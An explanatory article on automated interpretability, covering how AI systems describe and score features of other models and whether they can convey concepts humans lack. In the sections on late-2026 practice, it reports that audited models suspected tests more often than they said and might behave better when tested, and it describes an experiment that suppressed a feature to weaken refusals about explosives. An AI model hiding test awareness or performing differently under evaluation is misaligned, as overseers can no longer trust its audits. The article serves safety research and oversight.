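# Relying on AI systems to describe and check concepts humans lack

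## How AI systems came to explain other AI systems

Automated interpretability is the use of one AI system to explain what another AI system represents internally. It is a branch of interpretability research, which studies the inside of a trained model as well as its answers. It usually produces short descriptions in plain English, such as "words for family members", each covering one small part of the model's inner workings. AI systems can now write millions of these descriptions, and the AI company Anthropic uses them when it checks a new model for dangerous behaviour before release. Many describe things any reader would recognise, such as pronouns or web addresses, but some may describe concepts that no human has. People cannot check those descriptions against what they already know, which makes it much harder to justify believing them.

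### Activations and features

A large language model takes in text and predicts the text that follows. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of entries long. If the model has inferred that the narrator of a story is a doctor, that information must be encoded somewhere in its activations, but a person looking at them sees only numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call activations "opaque to a human reader".

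Researchers try to break a model's activations into features, which are patterns they treat as single units of what the model represents. A neuron is one of the numbers a model computes inside a layer, and it "fires" when its value is high. Single neurons often make poor features, because many of them fire on things with no visible connection. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. In Feldhus and Kopf's account (2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*), a model represents a vast number of concepts by storing each one as a combination of neurons, so any one neuron helps represent several concepts.

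A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activation from that longer list. In symbols:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is a list of numbers, the same length as x, that the autoencoder learned in training and reuses for every input. Each f measures how strongly the matching feature is present in this activation. Researchers train the two halves together so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original while almost all the f's stay at zero. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders, some with 131,000 features or more, in which only a few dozen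 features were active at a time.

Because so few features can be active at once, many of them match something a person can recognise. Paulo and colleagues looked at some of the features active in a random sentence from the web, in which a man reports speaking with a woman about an "awesome opportunity". One responded to feminine pronouns and other signs that a woman is present, and another to pronouns that open a quotation.

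This procedure does not name the directions it finds, however. Training compares numbers with other numbers and leaves the researcher with a numbered list of directions. One example is feature 157 at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, a Google model. Paulo and colleagues found no simple pattern in the text on which this feature was active. They could interpret it only after an experiment showed that activating it makes the model produce words related to reputation. A person or an AI system has to do that kind of work for every entry in the list.

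Some researchers doubt that the untangling step is needed. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the classic evidence for superposition was misread and that most single neurons in modern networks are understandable without untangling. The claim divided the field. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Whoever is right, neurons also come without labels, so the labelling problem remains.

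### From passages to a score

Automated interpretability involves three roles. The target model is the AI system whose inner workings are being explained. The describer is an AI system that writes a description of a feature or activation in the target model. The checker is an AI system or automatic procedure that tests whether the description is right. The describer and the checker are often two copies of the same model.

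Paulo and colleagues ran the target model over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where and how strongly each feature was active. For each feature, they then picked 40 short passages, marked the words on which it was active, and gave the passages to the describer, Llama 3.1 70b, an open model from Meta. They asked it for a concise account of what the marked words had in common.

When the describer received only the passages with the strongest activation, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another, whether in chemistry, computing or a physical barrier. When it received passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it gave a messier description that included words for separation, such as "buffers", "zones" and "cushions", but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series.

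To choose between the two descriptions, the researchers used a checker, again Llama 3.1 70b. It received a description and a shuffled set of passages, and had to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. The prediction score measures how well the checker does this. The checker was correct 74% of the time with the tidy description and 93% with the messy one. Descriptions assigned at random typically score about 51%, close to chance. A second test, in which the checker judged marked words instead of whole passages, ranked the two descriptions the same way.

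The messy description may have scored higher because part of what this feature tracks seems to be spelling, and a describer that saw only the strongest passages had no way to find that out. But more variety does not always help. For a feature to do with food and leftovers, the strongest passages led to a good description, which scored 89%, while the mixed passages led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. Without some kind of check, a user would not have known which descriptions to discard.

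### Why AI does the work

Until 2023, people mostly explained neurons by hand, one at a time. In May of that year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave the first large demonstration that a machine could do this work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and to check those descriptions. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short description. Then, using only this description, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of a text. The description's score measured how well the predictions tracked the real values.

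The team did this for all 307,200 neurons, and most of the results were bad. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than humans did. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. The project's achievement was to attempt a description of every neuron in a model, using a procedure that could be rerun with better describers.

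Sparse autoencoders then made the labelling job far bigger, because they produce many more features than a model has entries in one activation. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Much of the saving came from checking descriptions with a yes-or-no question about a whole passage instead of a numerical prediction for every word.

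Checking descriptions can still cost more than generating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied the same tools to a small Llama model. Describing 540 features cost about $5, and scoring the descriptions cost about $45.

Human labour would cost far more than this. At five minutes per feature, one person would need 125,000 hours, or about sixty years of full-time work, to describe 1.5 million features. In EleutherAI's comparison, one of the researchers described 35 features, while each model described 350. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written by Llama 3.1 70b and by Claude scored about as well as those written by a human. At least for ordinary features, then, researchers use AI because it is cheaper and faster than people and its descriptions are good enough.

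### The practice in late 2026

The describers of 2023 only read a list of passages, but some newer ones, called interpretability agents, plan and run their own experiments on the target model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used such agents to describe the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model. Given one of these descriptions, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It could also write new text that made the neuron fire harder than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The test behind the 95% figure was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. A description can be much less exact if it only has to distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one, rather than from a passage about Utah. Even so, this is a large improvement on 2023, when nearly all descriptions of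 neurons scored poorly.

Another, newer kind of describer, the verbalizer, takes an activation as input and puts it into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one such method, which the company had already used to audit two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, before deploying them. The descriptions suggested that the models suspected a test more often than they said so. This matters to an auditor because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The Mythos Preview audit also used sparse autoencoder features, whose labels included "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary.

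By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting statistics based on readings of this kind. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each test, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic's wording leaves the real prevalence unclear, and that the company barely estimates how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

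Demand for such descriptions is likely to grow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards present-day safety work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people catch less by reading their output. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by independent methods before relying on them.

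### When no human holds the concept

A person can check an AI system's description of an ordinary feature at any point. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of that neuron does not mention John. Anyone who sees the two cases side by side can spot the omission, because they already know that John is a name.

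An alien concept is a concept that a model uses and that no human yet holds. OpenAI recognized this possibility from the start, and in 2023 it listed among the limits of its method that neurons might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". If a describer writes a fluent line about such a feature, nobody can confirm that the line is right just by reading it, as they could with buffers or with John. Can an AI still describe the concept correctly, and can another AI check the description?

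One objection is that the describer learned its words and distinctions from human text. If a concept falls outside them, the describer may be unable to express it and may describe the nearest familiar idea instead.

The other objection is that adding a second AI as a checker would move the problem of trust without solving it. People who cannot judge the description themselves have to rely on the checker, and they need some reason to believe its verdict.

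## What it means for humans to lack a concept

Both objections assume that a model can have a concept that people lack. People can lack a concept to different degrees, and the more completely they lack it, the lower the chance of describing it to them.

### Having a concept

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates: a mental representation, an abstract object such as a word's meaning, and an ability. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about cats. Critics object that this view explains little about the mental processes behind the ability. But it suits a comparison between people and AI systems, because a researcher can test what each can do without first deciding whether a neural network has a mind.

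On this approach, a person or an AI system has a concept if they can use it to sort new cases, draw inferences and carry out a task. Some theorists also require that a thinker be able to combine the concept freely with their other concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this influential requirement, which is called the generality constraint. Someone who could pick out cats but could never wonder whether a cat was hungry would not meet it.

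*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, a person or program that has learned what a beak is can use it to identify birds. In practice, the researchers count something as a concept if teaching it to another agent helps that agent with a task, which they call transfer. The other agent can be an AI, so a concept could pass this test even if no human could learn it. The test also doesn't depend on words, which allowed the researchers to look for new concepts in AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself.

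Schut and colleagues picture what humans know and what machines know as two overlapping circles, H and M. They argue that most interpretability research has tried to fit everything in M into the overlap. Alien concepts are in the part of M outside H.

Nobody knows how many of the concepts machines use are ones humans lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they expect differences even in the concepts the two seem to share. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the machine's concept its own label, because it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. If they are right, people can lack a concept without noticing,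 because they use a familiar word for it.

Their main example of a concept outside H is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They suggest only that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind the move. They also consider the objection that the gap will close as models grow, since larger models have come to write and reason more like people, but reply that systems that outperform humans should widen it. That reply is most convincing for board games, where a system can learn from its own play. A language model learns first from human text, so its concepts may stay closer to ours.

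### Three grades of lacking

The mildest case is an unnamed concept, which has no single word but can be described in a phrase. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which has no English equivalent, though an English speaker gets most of the idea from the phrase "warmth and cosiness in company". If an AI finds the right phrase in ordinary language for an unnamed concept, people who read it have the concept too and can try it out on new cases themselves.

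A wordless concept is one that people could learn from examples but that no usable phrase conveys. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description in natural language may exist for any concept, but it might be very long and cumbersome. The complete arithmetic of a network trivially describes everything the network does, but nobody thinks that reading it amounts to understanding. Whether a concept is unnamed or wordless therefore depends on how long a description a reader can take in and apply.

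An AI can only partly describe a concept that humans have no word for. It can name the nearest familiar ideas, say how the concept differs from them, and choose good examples, but the learner has to get the rest from the examples. Schut and colleagues relied on examples when they showed chess grandmasters sample positions instead of definitions. Another aid is new notation, which the philosopher David Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for recording thoughts of an AI system that our language may not be able to express. He accepts that the notation might capture them imperfectly.

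An unlearnable concept is one that people could not acquire in practice, however well someone taught them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term "alien concept" for unlearnable concepts. They argue that if such concepts are common and important in AI systems, interpretability as a project may be flawed. The hopeful alternative is a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. Its strong version holds that humans could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version claims this only for most of what is important. They offer no argument for either version and ask other researchers to prove or refute them.

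The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whom the *Concepts* entry quotes, thinks there can be concepts that humans will never acquire, either because human intellect is too limited or because the sun will destroy humanity first. His second reason suggests that a concept can be out of reach simply because learning it would take too long. If a concept is a representation in somebody's mind, a concept that nobody could ever have sounds like a contradiction, but Peacocke's opponents agree that such concepts can exist, and treat them as types of representation that no mind happens to contain.

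No description could teach people a concept they are unable to learn, but an AI could still tell them true things about it. For example, it might correctly report that a feature is active shortly before the model refuses a request, which could help an auditor who has no idea what the feature represents. A description that no human could apply might also teach a second AI to sort new cases.

A concept's grade also depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues recruited world chess champions because top players were the most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. A concept that champions can learn may be unlearnable for a beginner, at least for many years.

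### Grue, and features nobody can see

"Grue" is an awkward case, because people can define it perfectly well and yet never use it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented it in the 1940s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets it out, with t standing for some future time, a thing x is grue if either of these holds:

- someone examines x before t, and x is green;
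- nobody examines x before t, and x is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. The same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the former implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the latter implies that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out for mentioning a time in its definition, because whether a word's definition does so depends on which words are basic. He defined a partner, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. W. V. Quine added an evolutionary reason, which is that noticing which things were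 green helped our ancestors to survive.

People can have one of the abilities that make up a concept without relying on another. For example, they can sort things by whether they are grue, which *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out takes only a colour detector and a clock, but they don't use grue to predict anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* uses this case to show that only some concepts can support good inferences from past cases to new ones.

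This matters for describers because they also generalise from a limited number of cases. Suppose a feature is active on green things in news reports and on blue things in fiction. A describer shown only news reports would write "green", which would fit every passage it was shown. It would have the words for the right description, but those passages would give it no reason to combine them.

A network might also rely on patterns that people cannot perceive. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects Goodman's puzzle with images that fool image-recognition systems. In the best-known example, a change too slight for people to see makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Buckner discusses a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that challenged researchers' early view that such errors showed networks had memorised noise. Networks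 trained only on doctored images classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers removed the imperceptible patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. The patterns evidently carried information about what was in the pictures.

These patterns are good but uncertain candidates for unlearnable concepts. In another experiment that Buckner describes, people looked at images that seem meaningless but that networks label with confidence. For most of the images, they guessed the network's label more often than chance, so people can evidently pick up some of what networks respond to. Buckner also warns that some of the patterns may be artifacts, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help with prediction without being a feature of the scene. That distinction matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to learn about the world from the network,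 but less to an auditor, who needs to know what the network relies on either way.

### Features that express no concept

A feature can also be hard to describe because it combines several concepts, like the neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, argues that standard automated methods assume one concept per feature and so create an illusion of a single meaning. Schut and colleagues' definition requires a concept to be a minimal unit, so a mixture does not count as one. People already have the concepts they need to understand the mixture, and the correct description is a list of them.

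One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, was active when the model was being sycophantic, and researchers labelled it "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that the feature may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than an idea the model is using, since a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery or even having the concept.

It can be hard to tell a mixture from an alien concept. Two groups of passages might look unrelated to us because they are unrelated, or because the model has learned a connection we have missed. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents: the information it carries about the input, and how the system then uses it. The second kind helps here. If the model later treats cats and cars quite differently, a neuron that responds to both is probably a mixture. If it treats them alike across many tasks, they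 may have something in common that people have not noticed. A describer that only reads the passages on which a feature is active has only the first kind of evidence.

### A feature that only looked opaque

Chalmers reports that just under half of the features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. The rest are not necessarily alien concepts, since some may be mixtures and others may just need more work to interpret.

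*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) tested the last possibility. Interpretability agents formed a hypothesis about a feature, wrote new text to test it, measured how strongly the feature responded, and revised the description over several rounds. On features that are difficult to interpret, their descriptions gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing automated methods. Through these experiments, an agent found that one feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers was active on words that mark conceptual parallelism. Unless that phrase is only the nearest familiar approximation, the feature was never beyond human understanding.

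The researchers concluded that many features thought to be uninterpretable may just be hard to describe in a single attempt, and they raised their estimate of how many features humans could eventually understand. The agent in *Automating interpretability with agents* could also test hypotheses and refine its descriptions, and it could alter the target model's activations to see what changed. However, it only matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing features in one pass. Human experts with a full set of tools for inspecting features scored lower than both.

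Extra rounds of experiments do not reliably improve descriptions. But the experts' poor scores make it risky to call a feature unlearnable just because a person has looked at it and given up. Nobody has a test that distinguishes an unlearnable concept from one that people have not yet worked out, and every failure so far could have come from either.

### Could a whole system of concepts be beyond us?

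A more worrying possibility than humans lacking a single concept is a model whose concepts are all, or nearly all, beyond human understanding. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) famously argued that we could never recognise a completely different conceptual scheme, meaning a whole system of concepts through which someone makes sense of the world. He identified schemes with languages, and counted languages that translate into one another as one scheme. Speakers with a completely different scheme would therefore have a language we could not translate at all.

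To recognize sounds as a language, we have to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions. Davidson thought we probably couldn't credit anyone with beliefs as detailed as speech requires unless we could translate their words.

An interpreter would not solve the problem either. Davidson imagines a language, Saturnian, that we can translate into English, and another, Plutonian, that can be translated into Saturnian but not into English. If a Saturnian told us that he was translating Plutonian, we would have to ask whether we had understood him correctly. Readers would be in much the same position if an AI describer claimed to report on a thoroughly untranslatable model.

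Davidson then looks for a way to identify a scheme without translating it. One idea is that a scheme organises the world or our experience. Davidson objects that organising something, such as a closet, means arranging the separate things already in it, and a language that sorted familiar things would be much like our own. The other idea is that a scheme fits the evidence. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. He denies that we understand truth in a language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that an adequate theory of truth must yield, for every sentence in the language, a statement like the one Goldberg (2012) gives in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*. It says that "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates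 the Spanish sentence.

If the argument works, it counts against large sets of unlearnable concepts. It does not affect unnamed or wordless concepts, because people can come to share those. Whether it works is disputed. Goldberg notes that Davidson rules out only two ways a scheme might relate to the world, and there may be others. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that the step from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes" rests on an equivocation.

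Davidson's argument is also about speakers, and a neural network gives us evidence other than speech. We don't have to translate anything inside AlphaZero to see that it wins at chess, and its winning is a reason to think it has some kind of knowledge. Davidson could fairly reply that we recognise winning only because we already share the rules and the aim of the game. This suggests that any model we can recognise as skilled has at least something in common with us.

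Even if Davidson's argument is right, it does not rule out individual untranslatable concepts. He grants that one language may have a predicate that matches nothing in another. "We can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough", he writes, because everything that does translate helps us understand the failure. A model that shared most of its concepts with people could still have some that nobody had put into words, or even some that nobody could learn.

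Davidson also holds that no general principle can settle whether two people differ in their beliefs or in their concepts. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", a similar kind of boat, he may have mistaken the boat or he may use the word differently. The same doubt arises if a "sentiment" feature is active on a neutral sentence. The model may have misclassified the sentence, or the feature may track something that is not quite sentiment.

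Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect a local gap. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks, but a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the navigator acquires a third, depth.

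To find such contradictions in a model, the researchers take two known concepts, A and B, and a feature U that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model's activations. They measure how each pair is related, on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned), and give more weight to whatever affects the model's predictions. The three are "frustrated" when

sign(A, B) ≠ sign(A, U) × sign(B, U)

In the navigator's case, the two distances are opposed to each other, so the left side is negative. Both are also opposed to depth, and the product of two negatives is positive, so the two sides have opposite signs.

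Parisini and colleagues ran 50 simulations with a round Earth and 50 with a flat one, where depth has no effect on the two distances. Their frustration score was significantly higher for the round Earth, while a standard similarity measure that ignored the prediction task did not distinguish the two. The researchers knew in advance that depth was the missing concept. With a real model, people could learn from a high score only that their concepts left something out, and they would still need a description of what was missing.

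## Checking a description by prediction

If a description of a feature is right, a checker given only that description should be able to predict where the feature will be active. Prediction scores measure how well it does this. Nobody has to judge whether the description sounds sensible, so in principle the method could work for concepts humans lack as well as familiar ones. But the score depends heavily on which passages the checker sees and which concepts it can recognise.

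### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest version is simulation scoring, the token-by-token prediction that OpenAI used in 2023 for GPT-2 neurons. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula, which pools the tokens of all the test passages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

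Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and Σ is the sum over all the tokens. r is 1 when the predictions plotted against the real values form a rising straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The checker doesn't need to get the scale right, because doubling all its predictions leaves r unchanged.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activations on the five words of "Don't stop here, stop there" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. A checker with the full description might predict 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, which gives r = 1. A checker with only the description "the word 'stop'" might predict 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which lowers r to 0.61. This sentence is an unusually hard test because it contains "stop" both with and without "don't" before it. In ordinary test text,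 "stop" may rarely appear without "don't" or "won't" before it, and EleutherAI warns that a checker could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

Detection is the cheaper yes-or-no test on whole passages, which Paulo and colleagues used to compare the two "buffer" descriptions. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 active passages, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random inactive ones. Because the two groups differ in size, the score is the balanced accuracy:

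balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

A checker that always answered yes would be right about 50 of the 70 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the checker says whether they fit the description. EleutherAI marked the right words in 50 passages and randomly chosen inactive words in another 20. This can expose a description that picks out the right passages for the wrong reason. If a feature is active on the word "and" in recipes, the description "recipes" could do well on detection, but it would not help the checker decide whether "and" or "butter" should be marked. The test worked less well than its designers hoped because their checker was very bad at noticing wrong marks. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a 0.61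 correlation with simulation scores, so the results are broadly similar but the methods are not interchangeable.

All three methods are better at catching descriptions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and it will fail because the test is sure to include active passages that contain "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it will fail only if some of the inactive passages happen to contain "stop".

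### How half a concept can score 98%

Suppose a feature fires only when a passage contains both A and B, and humans have a word only for A. The describer sees A in every active passage and writes "A". Researchers then test this description on 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, 2 of which contain A.

The checker accepts all 50 active passages, because they all contain A. It correctly rejects 48 of the inactive passages and wrongly accepts the 2 that contain A. The balanced accuracy is

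(1.00 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.98

Now suppose that all 50 inactive passages contain A without B. The checker accepts every one of them, and the balanced accuracy is

(1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50

The same description of the same feature has gone from nearly perfect to useless. The checker can succeed on random passages without B because A is rare on its own.

Only a person or AI that already suspects B can deliberately write the harder passages. Researchers can partly get around this by searching for them. If 2 in 50 random inactive passages contain A, then about 1,250 of them would include 50 that do. Researchers could collect those 50 without any idea of B, by looking for passages that fit the description but leave the target model's feature inactive. They would learn that "A" is too broad. But to correct the description, they or the describer would have to identify B by working out what the active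 passages have in common that the new ones lack.

EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test and tried two others. The first took counterexamples from features similar to the one being tested, though the researchers did not fully account for features that tend to be active together. In the second, a model read a description and wrote ten new passages that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 descriptions, the passages did not activate it. The model may have written poor passages, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context, as "A" leaves out B.

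### Agents that test their own descriptions

Interpretability agents can run experiments to look for conditions that a description leaves out. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (MIT CSAIL, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent that studies image models. MAIA is a model that handles both text and images, and it writes short programs that call tools. With these tools, it can retrieve the real images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, and edit existing ones.

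MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The images that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations and tested each separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron responded more strongly. The pictures with and without the bow tie form a contrast case, a pair of inputs that differ mainly in the one respect under test. Looking only at the images that activated the neuron most could not have separated ties from chins, because those images contained both.

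MAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of neurons better than descriptions from earlier methods did, across several types of image model. They were often about as good as descriptions by human experts who used the same tools. The same held for synthetic neurons whose behaviour the researchers had specified, an approach from their earlier benchmark, FIND.

However, MIT CSAIL also reports that MAIA sometimes shows confirmation bias, wrongly confirming its first hypothesis. As a partial remedy, the researchers had a separate copy of the language model summarise each experiment's results, so that the copy with the hypothesis did not also read the evidence. MAIA also sometimes draws conclusions from very little evidence. Both faults would matter for the A-and-B feature. An agent testing the hypothesis "A" can generate many images of A, and if most of them also happen to include B, the neuron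 will respond and the agent will wrongly confirm its hypothesis.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to the features of language models. It divides the work among four roles, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5. An explainer proposes several descriptions of a feature, a designer writes text to test each one, an analyser looks at the resulting activations, and a reviewer decides whether to accept the description, reject it, revise it or test it again. The reviewer can accept more than one description, which allows for features that mix several concepts.

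Two of the SAGE cases are real examples of a missing B. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and automatic descriptions of them, described one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the description to "can't". Neuronpedia described another feature as locks and synchronisation in computer programs. That was correct but didn't specify what the feature excludes, so SAGE tested a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. The feature did not respond, and the new description explicitly excludes everyday uses of "lock".

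Han and colleagues compared the two sets of descriptions on predictive and generative accuracy. Predictive accuracy was a simulation score on new passages. Generative accuracy was the share of sentences, newly written from the description, that activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the original passages. In the deepest layer they tested of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, SAGE raised predictive accuracy from 0.52 to 0.68 and generative accuracy from 0.12 to 0.67. In one layer of the Chinese model Qwen3-4b, generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.23 while predictive accuracy stayed at 0.65. A description can therefore score fairly well on prediction even when most sentences written from it fail to activate the feature strongly enough.

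The comparison covers only ten features per layer. It also favours SAGE somewhat, because SAGE forms its descriptions by writing sentences and testing whether they activate the feature. Predictive accuracy is a fairer measure, and the gains there are smaller.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which puts more weight on contrast cases. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if a hypothesis is right, and 12 closely matched prompts that should not. It ranks competing hypotheses on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and uses their worst results to revise them. The first description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, and missed that the text was in informal French. After revision, every leading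 hypothesis mentioned the informal French.

A revised description beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original competed against the best hypotheses from up to four rounds of revision. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would still come top 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that revision can help.

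InterpAgent can also intervene on the target model. In one trial, the researchers suppressed a direction that the agent had linked to requests about explosives. The model became less likely to refuse such a request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and followed harmless instructions. Such an experiment tests how the model uses a feature, which predictions from passages cannot do. However, the agent doesn't count these results by default when it ranks hypotheses, and the demonstration involved only a few prompts.

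Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that language models are generally worse at writing informative test cases for abstract or context-dependent features, which is a serious limit for alien concepts. An agent can separate "can't" from "won't" because it knows both words and can think to test each. If B had no name, the agent would have no such list of alternatives to test. It might still find B by varying its prompts widely, as the agent in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* did with a feature that had looked opaque, but its success would depend partly on luck. Scoring is even harder when an agent explains a whole circuit, which is a group of components that carry out a task together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's apparent agreement with human researchers about a circuit can be misleading.

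### When the more careful description loses

An agent can learn from its scores only if better descriptions score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne found signs that they do not always do so in *Automating interpretability with agents*, where their agent only matched the one-pass software Delphi.

They began by checking Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2b, a small Google model. They wanted each description to cover most of the feature's activity, to be short, to hold up in edge cases, to have clear limits, and to mention any clear effect on the model's output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 descriptions, or 38%, failed:

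- 7 were too broad or too narrow;
- 7 described the input when the feature was really about what the model would write next;
- 2 were factually wrong, including one that said "short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u";
- 3 were unclear or far too long, including one of 89 words that listed days of the week and other markers of time.

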